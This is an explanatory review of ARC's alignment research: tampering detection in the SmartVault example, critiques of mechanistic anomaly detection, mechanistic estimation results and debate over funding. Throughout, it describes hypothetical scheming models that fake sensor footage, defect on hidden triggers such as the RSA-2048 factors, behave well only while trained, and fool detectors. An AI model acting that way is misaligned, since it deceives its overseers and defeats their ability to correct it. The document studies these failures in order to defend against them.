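To apply the test, overseers need a predictor like the one in the SmartVault, and a way to find out what it would forecast if the AI system took only some of its proposed actions. They raise an alarm if any of these forecasts shows the sensors disagreeing. They don't have to understand the actions, which may be in a code that no person can read.

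Matolcsi considers this a clever idea that may be useful in some cases, but has four doubts about it. One is that ARC had not worked out how to do it, or why it would need heuristic arguments. If the proposed actions were in English, overseers could delete half the sentences. If the actions were unreadable, overseers could still delete or change parts at random and look for contradictions in the forecasts. A related technique, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", is to add noise to a model's activations and see whether the model shows signs of deception. Matolcsi thinks such experiments are very promising, but they do not require a theory of explanation.

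It seemed to Matolcsi that ARC had added the idea after realising that its original proposal could not handle unfamiliar events, though he invited anyone who knew the history to correct him. Christiano's 2022 proposal for two sensors was in fact an earlier version of the idea, in which the detector leaves out parts of an explanation instead of parts of a plan. Matolcsi had heard ARC mention this possibility but knew of no concrete proposal for it.

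His second doubt is about computing time. A plan with 50 actions has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible subsets, far too many to check. He doesn't consider this a serious problem, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones. Removing one action at a time, for example, takes only 50 forecasts and exposes any plan in which some action is essential for faking one camera but not the other. A system could defeat this search by including a backup for every action, and overseers would then have to remove several actions together.

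A third difficulty arises if the AI system hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds another AI system to do it. The forecast then contains no contradiction, whether or not the overseers remove the hiring step. Without that step, nobody tampers and all the cameras show the truth, and with it, the hired people tamper with every camera.

As Matolcsi understands it, ARC would respond by removing parts of the explanation. One part might be that the hired people will doctor the first camera, and another that they will doctor the second. But the explanation may not be this detailed. People often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, there is food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Matolcsi calls these teleological explanations and doubts that any concise account of a world full of agents can avoid them. They are dangerous here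 because "a competent system wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

He also never understood what it would mean to remove part of an explanation. For example, an honest defence of the diamond works partly because gravity is constant, and he has "no idea" whether the forecast would remain coherent without that fact. He says he may have missed a version of the proposal that makes sense.

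An ARC researcher agreed in 2026 that when an AI system builds another, neither people nor the first system will be certain that the new one is aligned. ARC aims to align systems of the current kind and to give AI systems that do research the same techniques it gives human researchers, but it does not promise that every later system will be aligned. The reply narrows ARC's claims about AI systems that build others, but it does not help to detect tampering by hired people.

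The fourth doubt concerns a robber who tries to steal the diamond and doctor the cameras to hide the theft. An honest system protects the diamond and every camera. If the overseers remove the actions that protect the diamond and one camera, the robber can steal the diamond and doctor that camera. It then shows a fake diamond while another camera shows an empty pedestal, so the test flags the honest system. Checking what would happen if the system did nothing doesn't help, because the robber would then doctor every camera and they would agree again. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution. Redwood had noticed a similar problem with detectors that respond to signs of attempted tampering.

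### A schemer's usual reason

Like Filan in 2023, Matolcsi objects that a schemer may defect for its usual reason, which is to do whatever will help it gain power in the long run. If ARC defined a reason narrowly enough to flag the defection, many harmless new events would raise alarms too.

He adds that a schemer may already have done small harmful things unnoticed during training, in which case the trusted set would contain precedents for its later betrayal. He doubts that developers can build a training set diverse enough to be useful and free of such behaviour.

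The objection is weaker when the decision to defect depends on one simple fact, such as the date check in Xu's example. A more capable model might act on a complicated judgement that it can now get away with defecting. The detector would have to flag that judgement as new while ignoring many other new judgements that are harmless. Jenner had identified the belief to look for, that a takeover would succeed, but not how to find it. Matolcsi grants that a suitable dividing line may exist, but says he never understood why ARC believed that it must.

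In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how developers who know why a model makes good predictions in training could foresee when its accuracy will get worse. For example, they might learn that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. They could then correct the model before it has a chance to defect. This use of explanations does not depend on deciding whether a reason is "usual", but it still requires an explanation that reveals the condition for telling the truth, even though the model's answers in training are the same with or without that condition.

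### Facts with no explanation inside the model

All these applications depend on there being an explanation to find. Matolcsi doubts this even in pure mathematics, and the potential counterexample that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or nobody has yet found the simple explanation.

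This is an awkward commitment, as Matolcsi says, but one unexplained conjecture does not refute ARC's principle. Christiano points out that when a computational experiment gives a surprising result, people have eventually understood it in essentially every case.

Matolcsi is more worried about facts that a network learns from the world, which he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words tended to appear together in its training data. American political history explains why they did, but that explanation isn't inside GPT-2, so an explanation of the network has to take the pattern as given.

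Once ARC accepts some facts without explanation, it has to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in tests whenever a prompt asks it to. If ARC accepts this too as an empirical regularity, the explanation stops there and does not show whether the model is scheming. ARC therefore needs a criterion that lets it accept that "Obama" follows "Barack" but still requires it to explain the good behaviour. Matolcsi came to think this might be the central question of the plan, because his colleagues often postponed other hard problems until they could solve it.

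The ARC researcher who replied in 2025 first described a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. The researcher thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, and that ARC could revise its plans for MAD and low probability estimation along the way. Matolcsi answered that even this goal required solving the problem of empirical regularities. After talking to others, the researcher agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right", since any realistic model that might pose an alignment problem will have learned from real-world data.

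The only exception they could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. They did not find it compelling, because the model would still have learned from real data, an explanation of its formal behaviour might still depend on that data, and restricting the problem to formal cases would make the result less useful.

Another reader asked whether developers could formalize the whole problem by having one neural network generate the inputs and a second one identify catastrophes. This would make the problem mathematically precise, but the network that generates realistic inputs has learned from real data. ARC would therefore still have to explain the empirical regularities which that network had learned.

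Despite the concession, the researcher was not convinced that ARC had its priorities wrong. They thought empirical regularities were no harder than formal explanations, and would become much easier to study once ARC had a working notion of explanation. But they had moved towards Matolcsi's position and thought it was worth working on both at once to some extent.

### Correlations that exist only in the data

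*Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) shows how empirical regularities can make a numerical estimate wrong. Suppose researchers learn from an explanation of a model that it behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together in about one prompt in 125 billion. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correct figure depends on what people write, which even a perfect understanding of the model's internal workings would not reveal.

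ARC holds that an estimate needs to be only as good as the information in the model's weights allows. If the weights contain information about how unkindness and untruth are related, the explanation should include it. Otherwise, ARC does not expect a better estimate. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it leaves the estimates with little practical use, because most models contain no information about how often a prompt will trigger strange behaviour in them.

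He also found it unclear what "the model knows" means. It might refer to a probability that a scheming model works out while planning when to strike. Extracting that number would be valuable, but it would require getting the model to reveal information it is hiding, which is the ELK problem that ARC set out to solve. The phrase might instead refer to correlations that training has built into the weights. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand this second meaning and says he still cannot explain it.

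A scheming model can also choose a signal that no test will contain. In an old example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. One day people will have enough computing power to factor it, and the model will be able to check the factors by multiplying them. Until then, any distribution of test inputs gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Developers could train the model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, but this signal would contribute so little to the estimate that training would hardly change the model's response to it. ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods.

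The required estimates are also far more complicated than the single-token probabilities that Wu and Hilton estimated. Matolcsi gives the example that a useful method would have to estimate the chance that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random English words, replies with at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks this is clearly impossible to estimate reliably, because so many unlikely stories could lead to that ending. He has more hope for MAD, which he thinks may at least produce anomaly detectors that are useful alongside other safety methods.

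### How much effort each fact deserves

When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to define a measure of how good an explanation is, rather than draw a sharp line between facts that need an explanation and facts that do not. It planned to give a search program a fixed compute budget, set as a percentage of the compute used to train the model. The program would explain the easiest and most important things first, and ARC hoped it would explain everything that could conceal deception before the budget ran out.

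Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation. He illustrates it with a model that knows apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search program that rewards such connections might therefore use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and never get to examining whether the model is scheming.

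Limiting the search to the model's own reasoning would not solve this. A model's reasoning is hard to separate from its knowledge of the world, and some of that knowledge matters, such as its estimate of how likely a signal to defect is. The reasoning may also have endless peculiarities that the model cannot explain, just as people cannot explain much of their own psychology.

A reader objected that ordinary training already handles a similar problem. A language model learns to memorise "Barack Obama" but to derive facts about falling fruit from a general idea of gravity, without anyone telling it which to do. Training produces this by reducing the model's errors, and a good measure of explanations might guide the search for them in the same way. Matolcsi replied that training favours whatever improves performance, but the search for explanations would have to uncover scheming even when doing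 so doesn't affect performance, and ignore countless other facts that don't affect it either.

Another difficulty is that the explanation has to develop alongside the model, which spends most of its training only learning to predict text. ARC's answer was to explain why the model predicts text well, in a form general enough to adapt when developers later train the model to do something else, such as protect a diamond. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's abilities transfer in the same way, but finds it daunting. If a company were only training an old model further, ARC would have missed the stage when the explanation should have begun. He thinks ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

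By 2026, ARC had changed its view of both empirical regularities and capacity allocation. A researcher who had recently returned to ARC wrote in reply to Matolcsi's first post that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. In 2025 it had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities without an explanation. The researcher said this had been "scary", because ARC could then have treated a model's honesty in the same way. ARC now thinks it should be possible to predict from a chess model's workings, more accurately than by playing out a set of games, how much less often the model will beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. The reply offered no such prediction for a real chess model.

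The new plan also means the search program no longer has to choose what to explain. ARC wants one explanation, with roughly as many parameters as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. The explanation leaves out details without any structure, which ARC's new estimators would handle by using more computing time on a question.

Empirical regularities remain wherever a model learns from real data, and for these the researcher proposed to prefer simple facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the network, whereas "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. The second could be a basic fact about the data only if someone had selected the data by checking how this particular model responds, and no sensible learning method would adopt that strange hypothesis. ARC would therefore take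 the simple facts as given and derive the model's good behaviour from them and the network's internal workings.

This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it gives a reason to treat the two facts differently. But the researcher acknowledged that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and hopes to include roughly those that the AI system learned, by minimising the same kind of prediction error. Facts about outside tools, such as that a calculator gives accurate results, would be included in the same way. *Returning to ARC* also lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals.

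The researcher conceded that these changes make the plan look much more ambitious. They also move the difficulty earlier, so ARC can test it sooner. If ARC cannot explain how networks work in a well-defined setting such as a Python interpreter, it can no longer blame empirical regularities. Matolcsi had suggested a similar test in 2025, when ARC was trying to explain small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that explained several networks doing different tasks of this kind, and would then have some hope for realistic models. If the method worked on only one task, he would want to examine the details before changing his mind.

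## Late 2025 to 2026: ARC turns to estimating behaviour without sampling

In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small transformers, importance sampling had beaten the methods closer to ARC's theory. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation* describes how the team then went back to simpler networks with random weights and set a new goal of doing at least as well as random sampling. Eric Neyman wrote in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that ARC was progressing faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, mostly because the new goal was more concrete than the old ones and closer to a useful application.

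The application is a form of adversarial training. Developers use a slow catastrophe detector, like the one ARC assumed in its earlier theoretical work, to search for inputs that lead the model to catastrophic outputs, and they train the model to make such outputs less likely. Both steps need an estimate of how often catastrophes happen.

Neyman gives an example in which the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysing the model shows that the conditions are independent, developers can estimate each probability separately and multiply them. This takes about 3 million samples and gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

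### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as random sampling for the same computing effort. The quantity to estimate is a network's average output over random inputs. According to the conjecture, every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of the network's parameters has an explanation that is at most a fixed multiple of their length. Given the parameters, the explanation and an error tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

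- It takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error that sampling would have with 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the output has a variance of 1, the squared error can be at most 0.0001, so a typical error is about 0.01.

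In this version, the explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, a "context", and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. A short explanation cannot list a separate answer for each context.

The conjecture also does not include a method for finding the explanation. In a variant that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much computing time as the training. Neyman considers doubling the computing time well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

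To show why he believes the principle, Neyman imagines a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, which is too far from 50% to be chance. One possible reason is that some gates share inputs, which the explanation can include. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation can then identify those ten bits, and the estimator can try the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1.

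In that last case the estimator does only slightly better than sampling, so ARC aims to match sampling in general. It expects to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

### What ARC means by "mechanistic"

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, gives its working rule in a 2026 post on ARC's blog, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. An estimate must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also covers parts of the model, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimate may not rely on their being correlated on other inputs.

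Winer's example is to estimate how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three. The estimate takes the form of an average score, where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of factors and −1 if odd.

Suppose somebody checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number. Their scores add up to 40.

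- The sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000 = 0.04, which means that 52% of all the numbers have an even number of factors. This assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.
- The mechanistic estimate starts from a heuristic argument that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. The unchecked numbers therefore contribute zero, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Almost exactly 50% of the numbers have an even number of factors.

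The mechanistic estimator may check randomly chosen numbers, as long as it does not extrapolate from them. Winer admits that it could perform terribly if its assumptions were wrong. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores balance out, but they have not proved that the scores are unrelated. ARC holds that if they are related, some heuristic argument describes the relationship, and the estimator can be given that argument as advice.

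The rule against sampling matters for a scheming model, which may behave well on every sampled input. Sampling would count that good behaviour as evidence about all the other inputs, whereas in a mechanistic estimate the model's behaviour on those inputs must be derived from its weights.

### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most developed result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. An MLP passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer replaces the list with weighted sums of its numbers, then usually applies a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The length of the list is the network's width, *n*.

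*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random, untrained weights. Its algorithm uses one network's weights to estimate that network's average output when the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, without running the network on any input.

The algorithm instead describes the numbers at each layer using their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three quantities' deviations from their averages, and higher orders describe connections within larger groups of quantities. In a bell-curve distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

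The researchers choose the highest order to track, *K*, and the algorithm then works through the network:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. For each set of weighted sums, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. A new average is a weighted sum of the old averages, a new covariance uses the weights twice, and a third-order cumulant uses them three times.
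3. For each ReLU, it approximates the function by a series of polynomials (a Hermite expansion). It combines the coefficients of this series with the incoming cumulants to estimate the outgoing ones, and drops terms that should be small.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches the output, then returns the estimated averages.

A small network shows where the errors come from. One neuron calculates 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ from two inputs, and another copies *x*₁. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each has an average of 0.399. The series for their new covariance begins 0.150 + 0.029, already close to the exact value of 0.180.

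Suppose a third neuron subtracts one of these results from the other and applies ReLU again. If the algorithm assumes the difference follows a bell curve, it predicts an average of 0.227, but the true average is 0.178. The difference doesn't follow a bell curve because it is zero whenever both of the first two neurons were negative, which happens 35% of the time. Tracking higher cumulants can correct for this. The error is also smaller in a wide random network, where each neuron adds up hundreds of others and the sum is much closer to a bell curve.

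In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is also small, typically about 1/√*n*, so the later terms of the series, which contain higher powers of the covariance, quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues use a more accurate calculation for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When *K* is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these two refinements, the error stayed roughly constant as the network got wider.

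The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of width 256 has about 65,000 at second order, 17 million at third and 4.3 billion at fourth. From the third order up, the team can store them in compressed form, which cuts computation by a factor of about *n*.

### Comparison with random sampling

The team proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, its best algorithm matches sampling's accuracy with 1/*n* of the computation, up to a constant factor. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU, which is not a polynomial, comes from experiments.

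The researchers tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used. The table gives results for the compressed algorithms at width 256.

| Hidden layers | Result against random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
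| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once the algorithm includes fourth-order cumulants |

On networks with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than 1% of the operations. But they often take longer to run, because ARC has not optimised the code for the hardware.

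Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)*ᴷ*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth can multiply the squared error of a third-order estimate by eight. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks become arbitrarily deep.

The team also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. A third-order estimate using about as much compute as 5,695 samples had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with that much compute does worse than guessing zero. This reverses Wu and Hilton's result on transformers, but those were trained networks.

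Because the estimates are differentiable, developers can also use them to train a network. In a small demonstration, the team trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The reason may be that the method is only assured to be accurate for random networks, and the smaller network stopped being random as it learned.

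### Other random problems

ARC has found competitive mechanistic estimates for several other random problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of every plane in a random set. The algorithm adds one plane at a time and, after each one, replaces the exact answer so far with the best simple polynomial approximation. ARC uses the same approach to estimate the permanents of random grids of numbers and how often random logical formulas are true.

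ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats these problems together. Like cumulant propagation, the methods it describes alternate between a "deduction" step, which does part of the calculation exactly, and a "projection" step, which simplifies the result before it becomes unmanageable.

### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives a random MLP's weights and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. In its announcement, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

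According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first full round used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. The round offered $50,000 in prizes, and its compute budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in this round "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

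*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's digest of the public entries, describes how the other methods failed. One entrant found that carrying only averages and variances or covariances through the network gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Another reported that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and that the fourth-order method ran out of memory. The entrants measured these figures themselves, and the teams at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing. But four teams found analytic estimates useful as an aid to sampling, for example to cancel part of its random error.

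For the second round, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower (1,024 wide and 16 layers deep) to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC had beaten sampling. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines three parts analytic estimate with one part sampling and reports an error about 25% below its baseline on 100 public networks.

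In early October 2026, the organisers were still re-running the first-round entries on unseen networks and had not announced results. The second round, with $100,000 in prizes, was due to close on 17 October.

The first round is stronger evidence against ARC's current algorithms at that depth than against the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough algorithm exists. A reply under *ARC progress update matching sampling* makes the stronger claim that mechanistic estimates can beat every sampling method, because clever sampling uses structure in the network and a mechanistic estimator could use the same structure. But ARC has not yet found such an estimator for deep networks, even random ones.

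### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their activations are nearly Gaussian, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order connections important. An algorithm that drops everything above the third order may then drop those connections, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all.

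ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator after each training step by adding advice about which new connections to track. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

The advice might be a compressed description of the weights. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm, plus a random seed, is in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so Winer suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster.

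ARC has tried an easier case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Neyman reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution. ARC also has AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks that it cannot yet explain despite their small size. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

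### Watching the model train

ARC wants to follow training partly because a finished network could be obfuscated, in which case no efficient method could recover its structure from the weights alone. During training, each new piece of structure appears as a change to weights that the estimator already describes. Winer hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, the estimator's advice will come to include it. If a harmful plan later depended on a scientific fact that people did not know, the estimate of catastrophe could still account for it.

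Watching the training does not remove the need for real data, which was Matolcsi's objection. ARC is willing to learn facts about users from samples, such as how often they ask for homework help. Unlike the model, which training has optimised to look good to developers, the world's data has not been optimised to fool them, unless somebody has poisoned it. The estimator would fit a distribution to the sampled inputs, then calculate mechanistically how the model behaves on that distribution. In a simple case where the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, this gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the model. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems, although it now has specific technical questions to work on.

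### MAD on the back burner

Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. The required ingredients are mechanistic estimators, tools for spotting structure during training, a way to handle real data and a mathematical function that scores outcomes. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. He says he cannot begin to explain how MAD would work, and he does not think anyone else at ARC can either.

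He speaks for himself rather than for ARC, and says many of his colleagues are still optimistic that MAD is possible. ARC has mostly set work on MAD aside while it tries to understand why models perform well in training, which it would need to know for MAD anyway.

The new plan doesn't need MAD when a reliable function already defines a catastrophe. But the plan would not protect the diamond in the SmartVault if the function scored only the camera footage, and Neyman acknowledges that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could learn to fool the detector. Winer suggests that MAD, if it worked, could help with this problem. He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align a model to.

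Winer's post was still the newest on ARC's blog in autumn 2026, and ARC had announced no return to MAD there.

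## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over further investment

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he explains why he chose it over other urgent work. He argues for ARC's whole programme of explaining how neural networks work, and his argument does not depend on anomaly detection, which ARC had mostly set aside. Whether a funder accepts his argument therefore does not settle whether they should pay for MAD detectors.

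### Christiano's case for a backup plan

Christiano guesses a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI systems become broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers can no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

Most current research, as he describes it, aims to shape how models generalise from their training, to prevent malicious behaviour through monitoring and control, or to detect misalignment. He thinks all of this is worth doing but worries that the methods will fail together. Capable models may learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details, and then no attempt to shape generalisation would work. Control may fail once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Developers could then detect misalignment but would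 have no way to fix it.

Combining several methods reduces risk much less if their failures share a cause. Suppose that three methods each have a 30% chance of failing, and that any one of them working would be enough to prevent a takeover. All three fail in 2.7% of cases (0.3³) if their failures are independent, but in 30% if they always fail together. Christiano wants a method that could still work when the others don't.

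He also wants researchers to develop it in advance. Developers could slow down after existing methods fail, but he expects the delay to last months or years rather than decades, and considers even four years less likely than not. Immediate threats would occupy much of people's attention during that time. He also doubts that watching the methods fail would suggest better ones. In 2016 he wrote his best guess of what transformative AI would look like, and he thinks it describes the systems of 2026 well, so he sees little reason to wait for more information about the problem.

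ARC's plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. To achieve these goals, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models that learned from real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. The 10% estimate allows for a high chance of failure even if both bets pay off. For example, if the bets had independent chances of 90% and 40%, both would pay off 36% of the time, and ARC would reach its goals in time in just over a quarter of those cases.

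Christiano adds that if ARC is going to fail, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). An early failure would free the researchers for other work. He calls the bet falsifiable but does not say in the post what result would count as failure. He told one reader that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training, and that explaining the small AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone".

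### Working through the fall from 20% to 19.6%

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That reduction of 0.4 percentage points is a one in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

He does not explain how he reached this figure, which includes some benefit from smaller successes. If all the benefit came from the 10% chance of reaching the most ambitious goals, success would have to lower the risk by an average of 4 percentage points (0.10 × 4 = 0.4). He expects success to cut the risk "by a lot", but the average could still be only 4 points because other people might reach the same result without ARC's present work. For example, if success would halve the risk from 20% to 10%, and there is a 40% chance that nobody would have succeeded in time without ARC, the average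 benefit is 4 points (0.40 × 10).

The table keeps the 4 points fixed and changes only the chance of success.

| Chance that ARC succeeds | Reduction in risk | Risk that remains | Chance of preventing a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 points | 19.2% | 1 in 125 |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 19.6% | 1 in 250 |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 19.8% | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 0.04 points | 19.96% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0% | none | 20% | none |

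Even the 1% row might justify the work of a few people if they had no better project. The case for the work therefore depends on what else those researchers could do. On Christiano's figures, another project would have to lower the risk by more than 0.4 points to be a better use of their time. If ARC's chance of success is only 1%, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough.

### Better use of existing methods

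Christiano concedes that developers are not pushing existing methods to their limits, and that pushing them much harder could significantly reduce the risk. He calls this "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC". A takeover could happen because developers applied existing methods badly, even if those methods were good enough in principle.

One reader could not see how this was consistent with an overall takeover risk of about 20–30%. Christiano replied that people might avoid a takeover even if existing methods break down, by finding new methods or by agreeing not to build uncontrollable systems. For example, if existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and a takeover follows in 40% of those cases and about 13% of the remaining cases, each possibility contributes about 10 points to a total risk of 20%. Half of the risk would then come from cases in which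 better use of existing methods could have prevented a takeover.

Another reader thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods, arguing that most of what developers call alignment work adds training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no current technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. The reader pointed out that the recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models, despite very different investments in alignment. Christiano replied that he does count adjusting the training tasks as a technique and gives it a better chance of helping. If the reader is right, a backup plan is more valuable than Christiano claims, but it need not be ARC's.

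Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with only "a bit of effort" for the most promising new approaches. He considers interpretability research a competitor for that effort if it is ambitious enough that developers could train models against its findings. He thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed, but calls this his "own biased view".

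### Hilton's more modest case

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, made a different argument in his 2025 reply to Matolcsi. He said the best case for ARC's work was the more limited goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could apply to neural networks, rather than the full alignment plan or the hope of a useful by-product.

He expected such a framework to be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete interpretation of a network would be. This was his own opinion, and others at ARC might not share it.

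This goal is easier to defend than a complete alignment plan because it does not commit ARC to one use, but it is harder to weigh against other projects. Hilton gave no odds of achieving it, and research that is "useful for something" may not be more useful than other interpretability research. He thought ARC's top priority should be to find the concrete points that the disagreement depends on and test them.

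### Odds close to zero

Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He gave them about 0%.

| Who gave the odds | What has to happen | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, 2023 | Everything works out roughly as planned within about five years | One in seven |
| ARC's staff, according to Matolcsi, 2025 | The ambitious plans succeed | 10–20% |
| Matolcsi, 2025 | The ambitious plans succeed | About 0% |
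| Christiano in *Returning to ARC*, 2026 | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI | About 10% |

These figures refer to different versions of the plan and different deadlines, so the similarity of the three higher ones is not evidence that they are right.

Matolcsi admitted that his figure might sound overconfident. He thought the stakes were so high that even a small probability of success would oblige him to work at ARC. Raising his estimate only for fear of overconfidence would therefore commit him to a project he did not believe in, so he relied on his own understanding of the plan. This is a sensible way for one person to choose a job, but it gives a funder little help in deciding whether the chance is 0.1% or 3%, and the benefit in Christiano's calculation would be thirty times larger at 3%.

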